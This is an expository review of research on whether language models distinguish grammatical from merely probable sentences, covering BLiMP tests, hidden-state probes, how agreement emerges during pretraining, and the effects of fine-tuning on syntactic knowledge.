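The ungrammatical sentence is 100,000 times as probable as the one about the rusted key, because far more people want to say where a key is. But it is only a ninth as probable as its correct version. Both versions express the same message, so the difference in their probabilities comes from the wording.

A model could therefore have learned the grammar perfectly and still give many ungrammatical sentences higher probabilities than grammatical ones with a different meaning. Wang and colleagues found such overlap in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The models passed 75% to 79% of the minimal pairs in BLiMP. But when the researchers compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from anywhere in the benchmark, using average log-probability per token to correct for length, the grammatical sentence scored higher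 only 58% to 62% of the time. Critics such as Leivada and colleagues have taken overlap like this as evidence against the models, but Hu and colleagues' account predicts it.

The reply has limits. Some minimal pairs differ in message as well as grammar, such as "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here." Factors other than grammar and message can also affect a sentence's probability, as BERT's trouble with "combats" showed.

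A more basic limit is that the comparison measures how people word a message, and their wording matches the grammar only as long as they mostly follow it. The students in Bock and Miller's experiments still usually chose the right verb after beginnings like "The key to the cabinets". If a particular slip became more common than the correct form, a model that had learned the text perfectly would give the slip a higher probability, though speakers might still call it a mistake. Katzir's objection still applies to such cases.

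### Asking the model directly

Linguists usually find out what is grammatical by asking speakers about one sentence at a time. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues tested three OpenAI models the same way, asking whether each sentence was grammatical. The models were often wrong, changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question, and tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence.

Hu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the test sentences by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. By this measure the models did very well, except on the nested clauses that people also found hard. Leivada and colleagues replied that this holds models to a different standard, because people have to judge a sentence without seeing the other version. This is a fair objection to comparing people with models, but it does not show that the models lack the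 rule, since a yes-or-no answer about a single sentence also depends on how readily the model answers "yes".

A prompted answer also depends on whether the model understands the question and knows what "grammatical" means. Hu and Levy (2023) found that prompted judgements can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge of grammar. Wang and colleagues gave their six models a few worked examples before each question, but the two smallest, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, still scored close to chance on BLiMP. When the researchers compared sentence probabilities instead, both models got at least three-quarters of the pairs right.

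Larger chatbots do much better. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) showed models both sentences of a pair, in varying order, and asked which was more acceptable. They avoided asking about single sentences partly because their own early tests had shown the same preference for "yes". GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, was nearly perfect on many BLiMP paradigms, and the researchers then concentrated on those where it scored 90% or less.

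In one hard pair, "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" is grammatical and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes" is not. "Ever" depends on "only" here, but in the second sentence "only" is inside the relative clause, where it cannot license "ever". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, judged both grammatical and chose the ungrammatical one as clearer. Its paraphrases had lost the structural difference that makes the second sentence ungrammatical.

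Scheinberg and colleagues tried giving the models an explanation of the relevant rule, which another language model had written. These are the average scores on the hard BLiMP paradigms:

| Explanation in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated rule | 64.1% | 75.8% |
| All the rules in the test, together | 61.3% | 77.8% |
| The relevant rule | 72.5% | 90.2% |

When the models also reasoned step by step, GPT-4o reached 95.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 92.7%. Scheinberg and colleagues conclude that models can explain rules they fail to apply. But some of the gain may have come simply from pointing the other model to the relevant difference between the sentences, because the model that wrote each explanation was given the construction's name and examples labelled good and bad. The weak results when all the rules were given together are consistent with this.

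GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at least two generations behind current chatbots, so their remaining errors don't show the limit of what prompting can achieve. But even a perfect score would be hard to interpret as an answer to Katzir's question, because a chatbot may have learned to discuss grammar from textbooks. Wang and colleagues, and Li and Kim, looked for grammaticality in the hidden states of base models instead of using prompts or probabilities.

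### A probe trained on damaged sentences

Wang and colleagues needed many ungrammatical sentences for their probe and made them by damaging good ones. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books and changed each in one of three ways:

- inserting one to five random words, as in "They had to Krenz do it";
- deleting one to five words, so that "They allowed this country to be credible" became "They allowed to be credible";
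- shuffling five neighbouring words.

The method is crude and left some of the damaged sentences grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of 5,000 to be ungrammatical. For each model, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell the original sentences from the damaged ones using the hidden state of the last token, usually a full stop. They chose the layer where the probe did best on held-out sentences of the same kind, which was generally near the middle of the model.

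They then tested the probe on errors that linguists had collected or constructed, which are much subtler than random damage. The table compares the probe with probability for Llama 3.1 8B on five of BLiMP's categories. "Pairs" is the share of minimal pairs in which the grammatical sentence scored higher. "Any two" is the same share when the two sentences can come from different pairs in the category. Chance is 50% for both.

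| | Pairs: probability | Pairs: probe | Any two: probability | Any two: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 82% | 94% | 61% | 84% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 98% | 96% | 69% | 89% |
| Negative polarity items | 68% | 80% | 56% | 70% |
| Island effects | 70% | 74% | 59% | 71% |
| Ellipsis | 86% | 78% | 63% | 69% |

The probe's advantage over probability was largest in comparisons between unmatched sentences, where probability is weakest. In these comparisons, the probe did at least as well as probability in all 12 categories and all six models. Results on minimal pairs were mixed, and in every model probability did better on ellipsis and on words like "himself". The probe also did better than probability on CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, and on SyntaxGym, another set of grammar tests.

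A probe that detects randomly damaged sentences might respond to anything odd. To check, Wang and colleagues tested the probe on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one describes a more likely event. The probe was substantially worse than probability at identifying the more likely event. It is therefore more sensitive than probability to grammar but less sensitive to plausibility, as one would expect if grammaticality and likelihood were partly separate inside the model.

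The two scores were also only loosely related, with a rank correlation on BLiMP between 0.23 and 0.31, depending on the model. Adding a sentence's probability to the probe's inputs brought no consistent gain. The hidden states do contain information about probability, since a second probe could predict the average log-probability from them fairly well, explaining 51% to 73% of its variance. They also contain information about grammar, and the first probe had learned to combine the two in a way that favours grammar.

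The probe had learned only from English, but it often worked in other languages. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the model where it transferred best, with unmatched sentences:

| | Probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 66% | 83% |
| Dutch | 63% | 73% |
| Italian | 56% | 70% |
| Russian | 47% | 65% |
| Japanese | 59% | 70% |
| Chinese | 58% | 67% |

In Llama 3.2 1B the gains were much smaller, one or two points in Dutch, Italian and Chinese, and none in Japanese. On Dutch minimal pairs, probability beat the probe in all four models that the researchers tested on other languages. Probes trained in other languages transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' internal representations, but those probes were also trained on different material, existing sets of grammaticality judgements, so the comparison can't separate the effect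 of the language from that of the training examples.

### One direction in 25 models

Li and Kim used an even simpler probe, on base models ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction of grammaticality:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

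The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ·h is positive. Here θ is the average for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones, and h is the sentence's hidden state at its final token, after subtracting the average for that token. If the two averages in θ were (3, 1) and (1, 2), θ would be (2, −1). A sentence with h = (1, −1) would then score 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so the probe would classify it as grammatical. Because only the two averages are fitted to the examples, the probe has little capacity to memorise them.

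In their first experiment, Li and Kim computed the averages from 1,600 sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested the probe on BLiMP's 67 paradigms. They counted a paradigm as a success if the probe was significantly more accurate, and at least five points more accurate, than one fitted to shuffled labels. The smallest model, Pythia-14M, succeeded on only 13% of the paradigms, Qwen3-14B on 94%, and every other model on at least 40%.

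They then fitted probes to one BLiMP paradigm at a time and tested them on others. A direction learned from one kind of error often worked for a different kind, though accuracy at the end of the sentence was about seven points higher when both errors belonged to the same phenomenon. In sentences like "These dogs likes to jump", the signal appeared at "likes" and not at "dogs", as it should, because both versions of the sentence are grammatical until "likes".

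Li and Kim tested other explanations, including that the direction simply separates probable sentences from improbable ones. They fitted new probes to the least probable 20% of grammatical sentences and the most probable 20% of ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and should then have failed on ordinary tests. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and rose in some.

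Another explanation is that the direction tracks whatever makes a sentence sound acceptable, including whether it is plausible, true or easy to picture. Three results bear on this:

- Probes for grammaticality succeeded on 11% of tests of such properties, compared with an average of 56% when the test concerned another grammatical paradigm.
- When the test sentences were implausible throughout, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average.
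- Removing the direction of the other properties from θ barely changed the results.

For the last of these, Li and Kim subtracted the part of θ that lay along the direction for one or more of the other properties. Other researchers had used the same projection to erase grammatical number from BERT's hidden states, but here it changes only the probe. As a check on the method, Li and Kim also removed the average direction of probes for other grammatical paradigms, after which the probe could no longer detect grammaticality. The probes therefore share something specific to grammar, although the 11% shows that the separation from other properties is incomplete.

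Li and Kim also fitted probes to English in five of the strongest models and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. In the two Llama models, these English probes succeeded nearly as often as probes fitted to the language being tested. They succeeded far less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so not every capable model develops a direction common to several languages.

The signal is widespread but not strong. Even successful English probes in those five models classified only about 67% of sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Li and Kim probed only the last layer, which probably lowered the figure.

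Li and Kim's choice of method may also explain why their results appear to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. On minimal pairs, Li and Kim's probe did up to 13 points worse than probability in small models and up to 7 points better in large ones. Wang and colleagues' probe beat probability even in a model with one billion parameters, but they trained it on tens of thousands of sentences and used the best layer. The probe therefore partly determines whether a model appears to represent grammaticality better than its probabilities suggest.

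### Does the model use this direction?

Neither study answers this, because neither changed a model's hidden states and measured the effect on its output. Li and Kim leave causal links to future work. Earlier experiments give reason for caution. Lu and colleagues found a direction that identified the understood subject of a verb, but shifting a small Qwen model's hidden states along that direction changed none of its answers.

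Both probes also read the hidden state too late to affect the choice between "is" and "are", either at the ungrammatical word or at the end of the sentence. They may therefore have found a record of the error rather than the mechanism that avoids it. Nothing links this direction to the heads and neurons that carry number from subject to verb.

A record of whether the text so far is grammatical could still help a model predict what comes next, because carelessly written text with one mistake is likely to contain more. Li and Kim mention a similar explanation for why models represent truth, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements. They do not yet know whether grammatical errors cluster similarly in training text.

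An experiment could test this idea by shifting the hidden state at the end of a correct sentence towards "ungrammatical" and measuring whether the next sentence contained more errors. If it did, and equally large shifts in random directions did not have the same effect, the model would be using the distinction. Another experiment could test whether the probe partly responds to surprise. Li and Kim controlled for the probability of whole sentences, but a probable sentence can still contain one very unexpected word. The weak transfer to implausible sentences counts against surprise as the whole explanation, since those sentences contain unexpected words too.

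### What is at stake for linguistics

Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky, separate a speaker's knowledge of language from the memory limits and slips that affect what the speaker says. A theory that could not separate the two would be missing its main subject. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that models have discovered grammar without the methods that some linguists considered essential. Katzir (2023), replying to an earlier manuscript of Piantadosi's chapter, argues among other things that models do not distinguish grammaticality from likelihood.

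The two hidden-state studies weaken that argument. A model trained only on probability can develop an internal distinction that follows grammar more closely than its own probabilities do, at least for some models and kinds of error. Li and Kim go further and say their work settles whether models can distinguish grammatical sentences at all. That seems right if "distinguish" means that the hidden states contain the information, but too strong if it means that models have something like a speaker's knowledge of the rules, because nobody has shown that models use this information and it is often hard to find in the smaller ones.

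Katzir also makes a broader argument that these experiments don't address. A theory of human language aims to explain why people learn the languages they do, and why those languages share some patterns and never show others. A network that could learn any pattern equally well would explain none of this. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) describes a version of this view that compares a neural network to clay. Someone can shape clay into a human body, but the result teaches us nothing about anatomy.

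Futrell and Mahowald call this view and other dismissals of language models short-sighted. They have a good point about the clay. A sculptor has to know what a body looks like, but nobody put the agreement rule into GPT-2. The model learned it by predicting words, which bears on the old claim that learners could not get such rules from statistics. Researchers can also test whether networks take any shape equally easily. Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on artificial languages with word orders that no human language has, and the models learned them less well than English. That is evidence against the simplest form of the clay argument, but it doesn't show that models and children find the same languages difficult.

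The amount of training text is a bigger obstacle to conclusions about children. Llama 3.1 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens, vastly more than any child hears, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether a model could learn the distinction from a realistic amount. Pretraining text may also include language lessons and papers about grammaticality, including the BLiMP paper itself, as Li and Kim point out. A model could have learned some of the distinction from discussions of which sentences are wrong, so a fair test of what ordinary language can teach would need training text without them.

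## How do models learn agreement during pretraining?

Researchers study how a model learns grammar during pretraining by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters that developers save at intervals. The finished model can show how much grammar a model can learn from prediction, but not how it learned it. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can give it an agreement test or switch off its attention heads, then compare the results with those from earlier and later checkpoints.

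Few model families have public checkpoints from the start of training, when models learn most of their grammar. The main exception is Pythia, a family of next-word models. A full Pythia run takes 143,000 steps, and in each step the model processes about 2 million tokens and then adjusts its parameters once.

### Three stages

The random starting parameters and the order of the training text both affect what a model learns, so a single training run may be unusual. Michaelov and Arnett therefore used ten runs at each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They tested the models on sentences like "The athlete near the bikes knows", with every combination of singular and plural nouns, and on simpler sentences without the second noun.

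For "is" and "are", learning went through three stages:

1. The models almost always preferred "is", whatever the subject. "Is" occurs 2.5 times as often as "are" in their training text.
2. Between about steps 128 and 512, the choice came to depend on the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply on sentences like "The keys to the cabinets are" and fell sharply on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is".
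3. Accuracy then improved on all types of sentence.

The table shows what a model would choose if it followed each stage's pattern perfectly.

| Beginning | More frequent form | Form that fits the last noun | Form that fits the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet … | is (right) | is (right) | is (right) |
| The keys to the cabinets … | is (wrong) | are (right) | are (right) |
| The keys to the cabinet … | is (wrong) | is (wrong) | are (right) |
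| The key to the cabinets … | is (right) | are (wrong) | is (right) |
| **Average accuracy** | **50%** | **50%** | **100%** |

Between the first stage and the second, the model corrects its answer for one of the four beginnings but makes a new error on another, so its average accuracy would stay flat. The real averages, which also included the simpler sentences, improved little until steps 256 to 512, and sometimes fell.

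The other 15 verbs showed the reverse pattern. Their plural forms are more frequent, because "know" also appears in "I know" and "to know", and the models preferred them at first. In the second stage, the new errors came in sentences like "The athletes near the bike know". This reversal is good evidence that frequency drives the first stage, since a general preference for singular verbs would have affected all the verbs alike. The early preference was also much weaker for "stimulate", whose two forms are closer in frequency than those of any other verb in the set.

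Some singular forms, such as "admires", take two tokens, while the plural takes one. For these verbs the second and third stages came later. A model has to look back two tokens to connect the ending of "admires" to the noun before it, but only one token for "knows". Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn how common each token is, then which tokens follow one another, and then longer sequences. Chang and Bergen cite earlier studies that found the same progression from single words to pairs.

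In the second stage, a model might be following the nearest-noun rule, or it might only have learned that "are" often comes after "cabinets". These sentences can't distinguish the two, because the second noun always comes directly before the verb. Michaelov and Arnett leave this question open. They describe their study as exploratory, and it covers only English and only attractors in prepositional phrases.

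### The mechanism changes after the behaviour settles

Yao and colleagues tracked agreement during ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia and one of Pythia-1B. Under their stricter score, a model passes only if it prefers "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model would score zero if it always chose the more frequent form or always matched the verb to the last noun.

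Up to step 512, every model scored below 2%. By step 2,000, the smaller models had a median score of 96.9%, and Pythia-1B scored 99.0%. The models had learned agreement within the first 2% of training. By the end of training, the smaller models' median had fallen slightly to 91.7%, and Pythia-1B's score to 94.8%. At step 512, the models in this study still preferred singular verbs throughout, while Michaelov and Arnett's results already showed an effect of the last noun. The two studies used different sentences and verbs, which may explain the difference.

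The scores changed little after step 2,000, but the circuit behind them did change. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject they needed to control at least half of the model's preference between the two verb forms. In Pythia-1B, the number fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000. It was back at 41 by step 50,000, but most runs ended with a smaller circuit than they had at first. Two runs in which training briefly became unstable were exceptions, and their neuron counts rose sharply at those moments.

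The attention heads changed too. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb's position. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and neurons that had worked with one of the earlier heads gradually began working with the new one. In all 11 runs, the set of the three most important heads at step 2,000 differed from the set at the end of training.

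Yao and colleagues suggest that the first, more diffuse circuit serves as scaffolding for a smaller, more specialised one, but they have not tested this. Two checkpoints with nearly the same agreement score can use different components to produce it.

### When heads for syntax appear

In an influential earlier study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) retrained the standard small version of BERT from three random starts and tracked how well its attention heads matched dependency trees. For each type of link, such as the one between a verb and its object, they picked the head whose strongest attention most often joined the correct two words. They calculated the share of all links that these heads found.

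That share shot up within a short period, at around step 20,000. Accuracy on BLiMP began its own steep rise shortly afterwards. To date each rise, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t at which a curve f bends upwards most sharply:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score goes from 40 to 42 and then to 60 at equal intervals, the bend at the middle point is 18 − 2 = 16.

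One event may follow another without depending on it, so Chen and colleagues also interfered with training. A model normally learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the hidden words. They added a term for attention between syntactically linked words:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between linked words)

With a positive λ, training discourages this attention, and with a negative λ it encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps.

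| Attention between linked words | Prediction loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising attention between syntactically linked words throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points and prevented its steep rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the specialised heads are necessary for grammatical ability to develop. That conclusion is too strong, because the penalised model still scored 67%, well above chance. The penalty may also have removed useful information other than syntax, since linked words are often neighbours and the model attended less to nearby words in general.

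More syntactic attention heads do not mean better grammar. Encouraging a model to develop them did not raise its BLiMP score, and it made the model's predictions much worse. Across 25 separately trained copies of BERT, how well the heads matched dependency trees did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. A model may need a certain amount of this attention and gain nothing from more, which would be consistent with these results.

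The last row of the table suggests that different ways of predicting words compete. Without the syntactic heads, BERT learned to rely more on distant context. A short period without them early in training slightly improved its later predictions, but the advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the sudden appearance of the heads never happened, even after Chen and colleagues removed the penalty.

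Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that syntactic attention heads emerged similarly quickly in next-word models. In Pythia they emerged after about 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 1,000, which is between the checkpoint where Yao and colleagues' models failed almost every pair and the one where they passed nearly all of them. The timing hints that these heads may carry out agreement, but nobody has shown that they do. Heads that copy repeated sequences emerged at about the same time, so several abilities may have been developing together. When Aoyama and Wilcox discouraged syntactic attention in small GPT-2 models, BLiMP scores fell, as they had in BERT.

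The study focused mainly on human reading. In three of four collections of reading times, the models' surprisal best predicted how long people spent on each word at around the point in training when the syntactic heads emerged, and predicted it less well after further training. Models with these heads suppressed ended up closer to human readers, despite their worse grammar. Further training can therefore improve a model's ability to predict text while making its surprisal a worse predictor of reading times.

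### Why learn the structural rule?

The nearest-noun rule gives the right verb in most English sentences. One reason a model would still learn to make the verb agree with its subject is that ordinary text includes sentences with attractors, where the nearest-noun rule gives the wrong verb and so increases the loss. It is harder to say what a model would do if its training text had no sentences where the two rules give different verbs.

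Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data of this kind. In their agreement task, the training sentences fit both rules, as in "my zebra by the yak swims". The test sentences fit only the structural one, as in "my zebras by the yak swim". The other four tasks included turning statements into questions:

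- **Training:** "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?"
- **Test:** "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

In the training example, a model could move either the first auxiliary verb ("does") or the main clause's auxiliary and get the same question. In the test sentence, moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

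Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives, which set what a model learns to predict. In ordinary language modelling, the model predicts every word of the statement and the question. With the other objectives, it predicts only part of the material, such as the question or the missing auxiliary. Nearly all the models mastered sentences like those in training, but only language modelling led to high scores on the test sentences in all five tasks. It was still not completely reliable, averaging about 75% on English questions over five runs, with some runs perfect and others much lower. A similar objective, in which the model predicts only the question, word by word from left to right, did as well on some tasks with certain settings.

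A model could pass the agreement test by matching the verb to the first noun, so Ahuja and colleagues also checked every verb in sentences with several verbs. Always matching the first noun gets all the verbs right in 33% of these sentences, and the transformers did much better.

Their explanation is that the structural rule is simpler once a model has to account for whole sentences. To make this precise, they wrote grammars that could generate the training sentences and scored each one with Bayes' rule:

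log P(grammar | data) = log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar) + constant

The first term on the right is higher for grammars with fewer rules and categories, and the second is higher for grammars that make the training sentences more probable. The table gives the scores for 120 sentence patterns. It leaves out the constant, which is the same for every grammar. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit to the data | Total |
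|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: verbs agree with their subjects | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear: verbs agree with the nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| A list of all the patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| Any word can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

The structural grammar does better because it can define a noun phrase once and reuse it wherever one occurs, so it needs 38 rules. The linear grammar needs 63 because it builds the sentence from left to right, with separate rules for the same phrase in different places.

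With only 12 sentence patterns, there is less to reuse, and the grammar that allows any word order has the best total. A transformer trained on those 12 patterns chose the structurally correct verb about half the time, while one trained on the 120 patterns was right nearly every time. This supports the idea that variety in the training text favours the structural rule, but the evidence is a correlation across two datasets. Ahuja and colleagues do not claim that the transformers contain such grammars.

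Another experiment suggests that learning the structural rule does not necessarily remove the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that formed 30% of the test questions correctly and searched for subsets of its attention heads that followed one rule consistently. One subset got every test question right, and another got every one wrong while still perfectly forming questions of the type seen in training. Both kinds of subset were present throughout most of training. After the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a subset that followed the linear rule. Ordinary English also contains such examples, so it is unclear whether the coexistence of two rules explains the attraction errors of large models.

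Word statistics may also help a model find the structural rule. If "bark" usually occurs with "dog" or "dogs", a learner can work out which noun in "the dogs near the tree bark" is the subject, and then notice that the verb matches it in number. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) tested this idea by varying how well a verb predicted its subject in the training data. The probability of a verb's r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, all of a verb's subjects would be equally common, and with a very large α, the verb would nearly always occur with its most common subject.

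The models learned to agree with the subject when α was about 1.4, which makes the most common subject 2.6 times as frequent as the second. They failed when α was very low, presumably because the subject was too hard to identify, and when it was very high, presumably because there was too little variety to need a rule. If this also holds for natural text, familiar word pairs may help a model learn the rule, as well as being a rival explanation for its correct answers.

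### Learning from a child-sized amount of text

By step 2,000, a Pythia model has processed about 4 billion tokens, far more language than any child hears. But a model can learn from less text if it updates its parameters after smaller batches. In Aoyama and Wilcox's small GPT-2 models, which used much smaller batches, the specialised heads emerged after about 64 million tokens, compared with 2 billion in Pythia.

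The BabyLM challenge invites researchers to train models on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. Michaelov and Arnett cite its reports as evidence that models can learn simple subject-verb agreement from that amount. Chang and Bergen describe an even smaller case from 2021, in which masked models with 8 million parameters learned from 30 million words of transcribed speech addressed to children. The models did about as well on syntactic tests as standard models with over ten times as many parameters and a thousand times as much training data.

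The kind of text may matter as well as the amount. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mueller and Linzen in which models pretrained on either Wikipedia or speech to children came to prefer structural rules, but they needed orders of magnitude less of the speech.

Models do not develop syntactic attention by reading a very small collection of text many times. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trained small BERT models for 15,000 steps on fixed collections of 5,000 to 60,000 text sequences. Syntactic attention emerged abruptly, and only when the collection was large enough. The most common types of syntactic link all needed about the same amount of text.

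Given these results, the amount of text models train on is less of an obstacle to comparing them with children. But models can go through the same text many times, and Michaelov and Arnett note that models take longer to master agreement across attractors.

### Sudden or gradual?

Researchers disagree about whether language models acquire abilities in sudden jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the models. If the probability of "are" relative to "is" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, a pass-or-fail test records a change from wrong to right. Chen and colleagues tested this by plotting relative probabilities instead of accuracy, and the abrupt rise in BERT remained. They acknowledge that it might disappear with a different architecture or training settings.

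Averaging can make abrupt changes look smooth. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that models learn agreement through a series of "hidden breakthroughs" that affect different types of sentence at different times, rather than suddenly or gradually. Some of these changes improve a model on one type of sentence but make it worse on another.

How sudden the learning seems also depends on the unit of time. In the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied, agreement went from almost complete failure at step 512 to near-perfect scores at step 2,000. That interval is about 1% of the training run, so the change looks sudden on a graph of the whole run, but it covers about 1,500 parameter updates and 3 billion tokens of text. Pythia's developers saved only one checkpoint in between, at step 1,000, so we can't tell from the published models whether the change came in one jump or many small steps.

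## What does fine-tuning on a task do to a model's syntactic knowledge?

During pretraining, predicting the wrong verb form raises a model's loss, so training keeps correcting errors like "the keys to the cabinet is". If a developer then fine-tunes the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, that correction stops because the loss now depends only on the classification. Fine-tuning still changes the parameters the model uses for agreement. This could make the model worse at agreement, have little effect or, if the new task depends on grammar, make it better.

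Most of the evidence comes from studies of BERT and related models between 2019 and 2022, and these studies rarely used agreement tests. To turn BERT into a classifier, developers usually replace its word-prediction step with a new output layer that reads the hidden state of a special marker at the start of the text and outputs a label such as "positive". The resulting model gives no probabilities for "is" and "are", so researchers probed its hidden states instead.

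### Probing before and after

The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the pretrained model's hidden states at each layer, and record its accuracy.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the task.
3. Freeze the copy's parameters and train a new probe of the same design on its hidden states, using the same sentences.
4. Subtract the first accuracy from the second.

The experiment needs a new probe for the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can shift the hidden states so that the old probe's weights no longer fit, even if the syntactic information is intact. The usual doubts about probes, such as whether they memorise words, apply both before and after fine-tuning, so they partly cancel out in a comparison of the two measurements.

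If accuracy falls at some layer, there are several possible reasons:

- The model has lost the information.
- The information is still available at another layer.
- It is available at the same layer, but in the hidden states of other words.
- It is in the same hidden states, but in a form that the probe reads less well.

A rise in probe accuracy is just as ambiguous. If a probe reads only the marker at the start of the text, its accuracy will go up when fine-tuning moves information from the other words into that marker's representation, even if the model has learned nothing new about grammar.

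### Small losses near the top of BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the standard small version of BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs, the model judges whether one sentence implies the other. In SQuAD, it answers questions about Wikipedia passages. In dependency parsing, it produces the syntax tree itself. The table gives probe scores before fine-tuning (F1, out of 100) and the changes afterwards. The last column shows how much lower the scores were for a BERT with random parameters.

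| What the probe recovers | Before | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Phrase labels | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Dependency labels | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |

Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not erase BERT's knowledge of syntax, and describe the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points either way. The losses of 2.5 and 2.9 points after SQuAD are too large to fit that description, but they are still small compared with the gap between BERT and a random network.

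They also measured change without a probe. For 5,000 words in context, they calculated how similar every pair of hidden states was in the original model and in the fine-tuned model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the words' relative similarities had not changed. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changed the model little up to layer 7 and much more above it, while fine-tuning on parsing changed it from layer 4 or 5 upwards. In a separate test, they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, and accuracy on MNLI hardly fell as long as the last two layers could change.

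Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, reached a similar conclusion on five tasks. Fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved their original arrangement.

These results may understate how much fine-tuning changes a model. Merchant and colleagues found that hidden states changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Probes for syntax need annotated sentences, which usually come from elsewhere, so the probes may miss some of the change on text from the task.

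### Where the information goes

BERT was also more stable under fine-tuning than RoBERTa and XLNet. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned all three models on six tasks and probed every layer for parts of speech and simple phrases. In BERT, accuracy generally held up to layer 9. In the other two models it began to fall around layer 5, and the drop in the upper layers exceeded 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. At the best layer, however, both models lost less than 2%. Probing only the top layers of XLNet would therefore have suggested that fine-tuning had erased information that the lower layers still carried.

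Fine-tuning also removed redundant information about parts of speech. Durrani and colleagues ranked each model's neurons by how important they were for identifying parts of speech, then trained probes on only the top 5% or only the bottom 5%.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful 5%, before | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Most useful 5%, after film reviews | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
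| Least useful 5%, before | 94.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| Least useful 5%, after film reviews | 94.2% | 60.4% | 35.2% |

Before fine-tuning, a probe could identify parts of speech from almost any small set of neurons. After fine-tuning, the probe's accuracy on RoBERTa and XLNet depended much more on which neurons it could read.

Durrani and colleagues suggest that this explains their results from removing layers. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without its top six layers, and to 61.6% without its bottom six. But the later layers depend on the bottom ones for all their input, not only grammar, so the larger drop is weak evidence that the task relies on syntax.

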